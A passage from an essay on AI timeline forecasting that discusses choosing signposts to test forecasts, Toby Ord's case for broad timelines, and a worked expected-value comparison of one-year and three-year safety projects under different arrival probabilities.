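The first range runs from the low end of METR's estimate to its central figure. Revenue was on schedule and research may have been ahead, but the time horizon was four or five doublings short, which is about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months. No single pace fits all three, so revising the scenario would mean changing how its parts relate to one another as well as its dates.

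A good signpost must also be acceptable to people with different timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Ege Erdil co-founded. Another high score might therefore change Lifland's forecast but not Mechanize's. Success on long, messy jobs inside real firms would be a better test of their disagreement.

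Writers should choose signposts before the evidence comes in, because this makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction. In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt worked backwards from Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to what would have to happen first. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance and wished that the company had made intermediate predictions of its own. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast of AGI by 2027 and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to judge.

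### Planning across a wide range of dates

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so a narrow forecast requires great confidence that most of them are mistaken. Many of those experts, including Ord, are themselves very uncertain.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Or she might wait for the experts to agree, which probably won't happen until there is only time for a hasty response. Ord has suggested telling officials that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

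Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be planning too heavily around early dates. If transformative AI comes in 2035, plans that depend on today's officials or companies may be of little use, while a research field or organisation founded now could have years to grow before then.

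*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for compounding, based on the effective altruism community's historical growth of 10% to 25% a year. Ten more years at those rates would make the community between 2.6 and 9.3 times as large. That growth may not continue, especially if repeated failed predictions discredit the people involved, which Ord also worries about.

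One reply to *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This seems right for computer security or methods of checking what a data centre is doing, but it is less true of a campaign built around one president or one company. In his November post, thezvi calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later.

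Some projects can't pass that test alone, but planners can estimate how much value they lose. Ord thought a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

The same calculation works for a project that takes three years to produce results, such as training a group of AI inspectors. Suppose the project is worth 100 if transformative AI arrives after that and nothing if it arrives sooner. A smaller project produces results after one year and is worth 50 on the same terms.

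| Forecast | Chance of AI within 1 year | Chance within 3 years | Value of one-year project | Value of three-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 3% | 10% | 48.5 | 90 |
| Middle | 10% | 28% | 45 | 72 |
| Early | 30% | 70% | 35 | 30 |

The three-year figure in the first row matches Ord's forecast, and the second row is close to Kokotajlo's from early 2026, though his was for AI that matches top experts. The other figures are invented. The longer project does much better in the first two rows and slightly worse in the third. Splitting it so that the first inspectors start work after a year would improve its results under every forecast.

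The early forecast in the table assumes that nobody slows AI down, but a planner has to allow for a slowdown. Suppose the chance of one is 25%, and that it would cut the probability of AI arriving within one year to 5% and within three years to 20%. The overall probabilities then fall to about 24% and 57.5%. The one-year project is now worth 38 and the three-year project 42.5, so the longer project becomes the better choice.
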